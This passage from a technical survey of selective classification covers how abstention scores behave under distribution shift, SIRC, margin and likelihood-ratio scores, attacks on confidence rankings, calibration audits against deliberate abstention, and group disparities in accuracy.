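| Correct predictions accepted | 810 of 900 | 630 of 700 | 810 of 900 |
| Mistakes accepted | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 60 of 100 |
| Coverage | 83% | 69% | 87% |
| Selective risk | 2.4% | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

At hospital A, the ranking is as good as before, but the classifier makes three times as many mistakes, so more of them pass. At hospital B, the classifier is as accurate as before, but the score has become worse at ranking its mistakes. (The AUROCs count two accepted or two rejected predictions as tied.)

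A stricter threshold can usually bring hospital A back within its limit, but it lowers coverage. Hospital B probably needs a better score. Hospital A can also notice the problem without labelling any scans, because its coverage drops from 83% to 69%. Hospital B's coverage rises slightly, so it would have to label scans to find the problem.

Both patterns occur in published results. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) tested EVA, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet and on mixtures of ImageNet with altered images of the same classes. For the logit margin, one of their scores, which is the gap between the two largest logits, adding images with blur, noise and other corruptions raised AURC from 0.0233 to 0.0550. Relative AURC, which adjusts for accuracy, hardly changed (0.161 to 0.163), so this case resembles hospital A. Adding sketches instead raised AURC to 0.0590 and relative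 AURC to 0.197, so the ranking got worse too. Judging from these figures, the overall error rate rose from about 11% to about 20% in both cases.

### SIRC: rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

Every answer to an OOD input is wrong, so a selective classifier should reject these inputs along with its ordinary mistakes. An OOD detector, however, should accept any image of a known class, even if the classifier mislabels it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that OOD detectors often do well on their own benchmarks because they give these misclassified images higher scores, which does not help selective classification. A detector can improve its benchmark result this way without getting better at separating OOD inputs from correct predictions, as the energy score did in one of their tests.

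Their method, SIRC, starts from a softmax score $s_1$, either the MSP or the negative entropy, and adds a feature score $s_2$ that ignores the predicted class. One choice for $s_2$ is based on the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training data. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s_2$ on familiar images, the combined score is

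$$C = -(s_1^{\max} - s_1)\left(1 + e^{-(s_2-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma.$$

The first factor is how far the softmax score falls below its maximum. The second magnifies that distance when the features are unusual. For an image with average features, the second factor is 1.05, so familiar images keep nearly the same order as under the softmax score alone. If an image has an MSP of 0.90 but a feature score four standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 3.7, and the image ranks about the same as an average one with an MSP of 0.65. A very confident outlier is harder to catch, because an image with an MSP of 0.999 would need a feature score about nine standard deviations below the mean to rank that low.

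Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with nine sets of OOD images. For each score, they measured the share of mistakes and the share of OOD images that pass a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates and the classifier's 19% error rate. ViM is an OOD detector that adds the residual to the energy score.

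| Score | Mistakes accepted | OOD images accepted | Selective risk, no OOD images | Selective risk, half of inputs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 11.4% | 40.9% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% | 11.8% | 38.7% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 14.7% | 38.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 16.2% | 40.8% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% | 11.8% | 34.4% |

SIRC gave the lowest risk when half the inputs were OOD, but no score came close to restoring the original risk. About a third of SIRC's advantage over the MSP comes from using entropy. The MSP remained the best choice when OOD images were rare.

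SIRC also accepted few extra OOD images when its feature score failed. The residual was worse than chance at recognising frames from colonoscopy videos as OOD. Adding it to energy, as ViM does, raised the share of these frames accepted from 14.2% to 44.6%, while adding it to entropy through SIRC raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%. SIRC hardly helped with the most difficult outliers, which came from classes closely related to the known ones. It accepted 58.9% of these images, compared with 59.7% for the MSP.

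Later tests were less favourable to SIRC. Heng and Soh found that, with EVA, it had a worse AURC than the MSP on ordinary ImageNet and on all three mixtures they tried. SIRC was not designed for those mixtures, which contained only known classes. But in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) mixed ImageNet with images of unknown classes, and SIRC still did worse than the MSP with EVA (0.137 against 0.126). Xia and Bouganis tested only convolutional networks, so their results may not hold for large transformers.

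### Logit margins under three kinds of error

Liang and colleagues proposed evaluating a selective classifier on all the inputs it may receive in use. Their selective risk includes mistakes on familiar images, on images of known classes whose appearance has changed, and on images of unknown classes. Even a perfect detector of unknown classes would not prevent the first two kinds of mistake.

They tested two scores, the logit margin and the geometric margin. The geometric margin first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer, which turns the logit into a distance from a boundary in feature space. Unlike the MSP's ranking, neither score depends on the softmax temperature.

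On a mixture of all three kinds of image, EVA's AURC was 0.0656 with the MSP and 0.0543 with the logit margin. The difference was much larger among the most confident predictions, where selective risk averaged over coverages up to 10% was 5.2% with the MSP and 0.3% with the margin. On ordinary ImageNet, these averages were already 3.2% and 0.2%, so much of the margin's advantage comes from correcting a weakness that EVA's MSP has even without a shift. Lowering the temperature, which brings the MSP's ranking closer to the margin's, might have given some of the same improvement.

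Images of unknown classes raised selective risk most among the most confident predictions. On the mixture of ImageNet and unknown classes, the selective risk of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose almost to its full-coverage level as coverage approached zero, so a very strict threshold would have made the remaining answers less reliable.

The margin had no clear advantage on other data. On wildlife-camera pictures from both familiar and new locations, AURC was 0.100 with the margin and 0.101 with the MSP. On product reviews by both familiar and new users, it was 0.142 with the margin and 0.140 with the MSP. Liang and colleagues left the choice of threshold to future work, so their results concern only how well the scores rank predictions.

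### Selection by likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh derive their scores from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of the inputs it classifies correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that accept the same share of correct predictions, the lemma says that the fewest mistakes pass if the system accepts the inputs with the highest ratio

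$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

If a rule accepts some inputs with a low ratio and rejects others with a higher ratio, it can be improved by swapping a group of the first for a group of the second with the same number of correct predictions. The swap removes more mistakes from the accepted set than it adds.

This ranking is the same as the one in Chow's rule. If the classifier's accuracy is $A$, Bayes' theorem gives

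$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = \frac{A}{1-A}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

so the ratio rises and falls with the true probability of being right. The formula also explains what happened at hospital A. At an accuracy of 90%, an input with a ratio of 3 has odds of 27 to 1, or a 96% chance of being right. If accuracy falls to 70% and the two densities stay the same, the odds are 7 to 1 and the chance is 87.5%. The order of the inputs is still the best possible, but the old threshold now admits riskier ones.

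Heng and Soh stress that the two densities can include shifted inputs. But they estimate the densities from labelled training images, so the lemma does not guarantee the best ranking after a shift.

One of their estimates, Δ-KNN, compares an image's distance $u$ to the $k$th nearest correctly classified training image with its distance $v$ to the $k$th nearest misclassified one. In a feature space with $D$ dimensions, the density around a point is roughly proportional to $k/(N r^D)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $r$ is the distance to the $k$th nearest. The ratio of the two densities is therefore approximately

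$$\frac{p_c}{p_w} \approx \frac{N_w}{N_c}\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^{D},$$

and $\ln(v/u)$ gives the same ranking. An image at distance 2 from the correct examples and 6 from the misclassified ones scores 1.10, while one at distances 4 and 5 scores 0.22. The version used in the tests averages the logarithms of the distances to the $k$ nearest images. A second estimate, Δ-MDS, fits normal distributions to the features of correct and misclassified images. CANARY, by comparison, uses only the correctly classified ones.

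A weighted sum can combine either estimate with the logit margin. These are the relative AURCs, where lower is better. The CLIP column gives the average over seven test sets, six of which include shifted images.

| Score | EVA, ImageNet | EVA, with sketches | EVA, with corruptions | CLIP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.387 |
| Logit margin | 0.161 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
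| Δ-KNN | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.225 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.164 | 0.276 |
| Δ-MDS with margin | 0.155 | 0.172 | 0.143 | 0.177 |

Most of the improvement over the MSP comes from the margin. Adding Δ-MDS lowered EVA's relative AURC by only 0.006 on ordinary ImageNet, but by 0.025 with sketches and 0.020 with corruptions, so the feature distances seem to help more after a shift. For CLIP, combining the margin with Δ-KNN worked better still, with a relative AURC of 0.163. On product reviews, the MSP ranked mistakes slightly better than the margin did, and combining it with Δ-MDS lowered relative AURC from 0.401 to 0.387 on the shifted test set.

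The theory does not explain why the combinations work. If either score ranked inputs by the true ratio, adding the other could not improve the ranking. Heng and Soh avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the true densities are products of the two estimates. The gains suggest instead that the two estimates have different errors. No single score was best on every kind of data, as was also true in the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues.

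### Attacks on confidence

Small changes to images can ruin a classifier's confidence ranking without changing any prediction. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrated this on several ImageNet classifiers. In one test with ResNet-50, accuracy stayed at 76.0% while AURC rose from 0.070 to 0.437. A random ranking would have an AURC of about 0.24, so the attack ranked mistakes above correct predictions more often than chance would.

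A system under such an attack would answer automatically when it is wrong and refer the cases it had right to people. Monitoring only its accuracy on all inputs would not reveal the attack. Raising the confidence threshold, the usual precaution, could make the accepted answers worse. The attacker needs a good estimate of which predictions are correct, so the attack is harder to carry out on a large scale.

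Every method Galil and El-Yaniv tested was vulnerable to attack. An ensemble of five networks was more resistant than a single network, but its AURC of 0.279 in a comparable test was still worse than that of a random ranking. Monte Carlo dropout was slightly more resistant than plain MSP. For a SelectiveNet trained on CIFAR-10, the attack raised selective risk from 0.7% to as much as 8.3%.

Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an EfficientNet that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. Under a moderate attack its AURC was 0.127, compared with 0.185 for the ordinary version, but under a stronger one the two were almost equal (0.296 and 0.301). They conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. They suggest training on images altered to disturb confidence, but did not test this. An operator can still limit who can alter the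 inputs and regularly check the error rate among accepted cases.

### Abstention as a cover for refusing service

The owner of a classifier can also deliberately corrupt its confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but could attract a regulator's attention by rejecting them openly. It makes its model report low confidence for that group, so the lender appears cautious when it sends them to a slow, demanding review that many will abandon.

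Checking the model's accuracy would not expose this, because its predictions can stay just as accurate. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues lowered a credit model's confidence for people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. Its accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after. In another, they lowered the confidence of a network that estimates age from photographs when the photograph showed a white man, and its accuracy stayed at 57%.

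The manipulation makes the model's calibration worse, which an audit can detect. If a model assigns 60% confidence to its predictions for some applicants and 94% of those predictions are correct, its confidence is far too low. The proposed audit runs the model on a reference dataset, groups the predictions by confidence, and flags the model if the gap between confidence and accuracy in any group exceeds a set tolerance. In the credit experiment, the average calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the gap at the targeted confidence level was 11.4 points, so it is important to check each level separately.

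A dishonest lender could invent the confidence values it gives the auditor. The audit therefore has the lender commit to a particular model and prove that this model produced the results. The lender does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets it prove the claim without revealing the model's weights.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference example for the credit model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 examples. For the age-estimation network, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image, so 1,000 images would take almost four days.

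The audit can miss the manipulation if the reference data contain too few people from the targeted group. Models built without bad intent can also be badly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. Passing the audit does not show that a system serves everyone equally, because a model that has little information about a group can be well calibrated and still abstain on most of its members. Comparing abstention rates across groups would show this more directly.

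### Why one group's accuracy can fall

Abstention can harm a group even when nobody intends it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with a signed margin, which differs from the logit margin. For a two-class problem where the predicted class has probability $p$, they define the confidence as

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

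The signed margin is $c$ if the prediction is correct and $-c$ if it is wrong. A threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, accepts correct predictions with margins of at least 1 and wrong predictions with margins of at most −1.

Suppose a classifier sees 90 people from a large group and 10 from a small one. The margins for the small group are −2.0, −1.6, −1.3, −1.1, −0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the classifier answers for five of these 10 people and is wrong about four of those five.

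| | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 81 of 90 (90%) | 72 of 73 (98.6%) |
| Small group | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Everyone | 85 of 100 (85%) | 73 of 78 (93.6%) |

Average accuracy rises by almost nine points while the small group's accuracy halves. The system also defers half of the small group but only 19% of the large group.

Jones and colleagues proved how abstaining affects a group's accuracy for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal distribution. Raising the confidence threshold never lowers the group's accuracy on accepted predictions if its accuracy without abstaining is at least 50%, and never raises it otherwise. For example, if the margins are normally distributed with a mean below zero, mistakes outnumber correct predictions at every confidence level, and the ratio of mistakes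 to correct predictions grows with confidence.

They tested five datasets in which classifiers rely on misleading cues. In one, the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, and the misleading cue was gender. Accuracy for the worst group fell as the system abstained more. On three other datasets, this accuracy rose at some coverages and fell at others. One of these used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. Because patients with this condition often have a chest tube, a classifier can learn to look for the tube and then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those whom doctors have not yet diagnosed or treated.

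Abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when it helps every group. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

To check whether abstention itself favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct predictions and mistakes but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, the hypothetical classifier would accept 73 of the 85 correct predictions and 5 of the 15 mistakes, so the small group's accuracy would be about 63% instead of 20%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of the softmax score gave similar results.

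As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the network to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This made the groups' accuracies more similar before any abstention. Abstaining then raised the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at a rate close to that of the random reference, although small gaps remained for the X-rays and for a set of bird photographs. The method requires a group label for each training example, and these labels are often unavailable. Jones and colleagues left open how to account for unequal coverage, which matters wherever deferral means a longer wait or a harder application.
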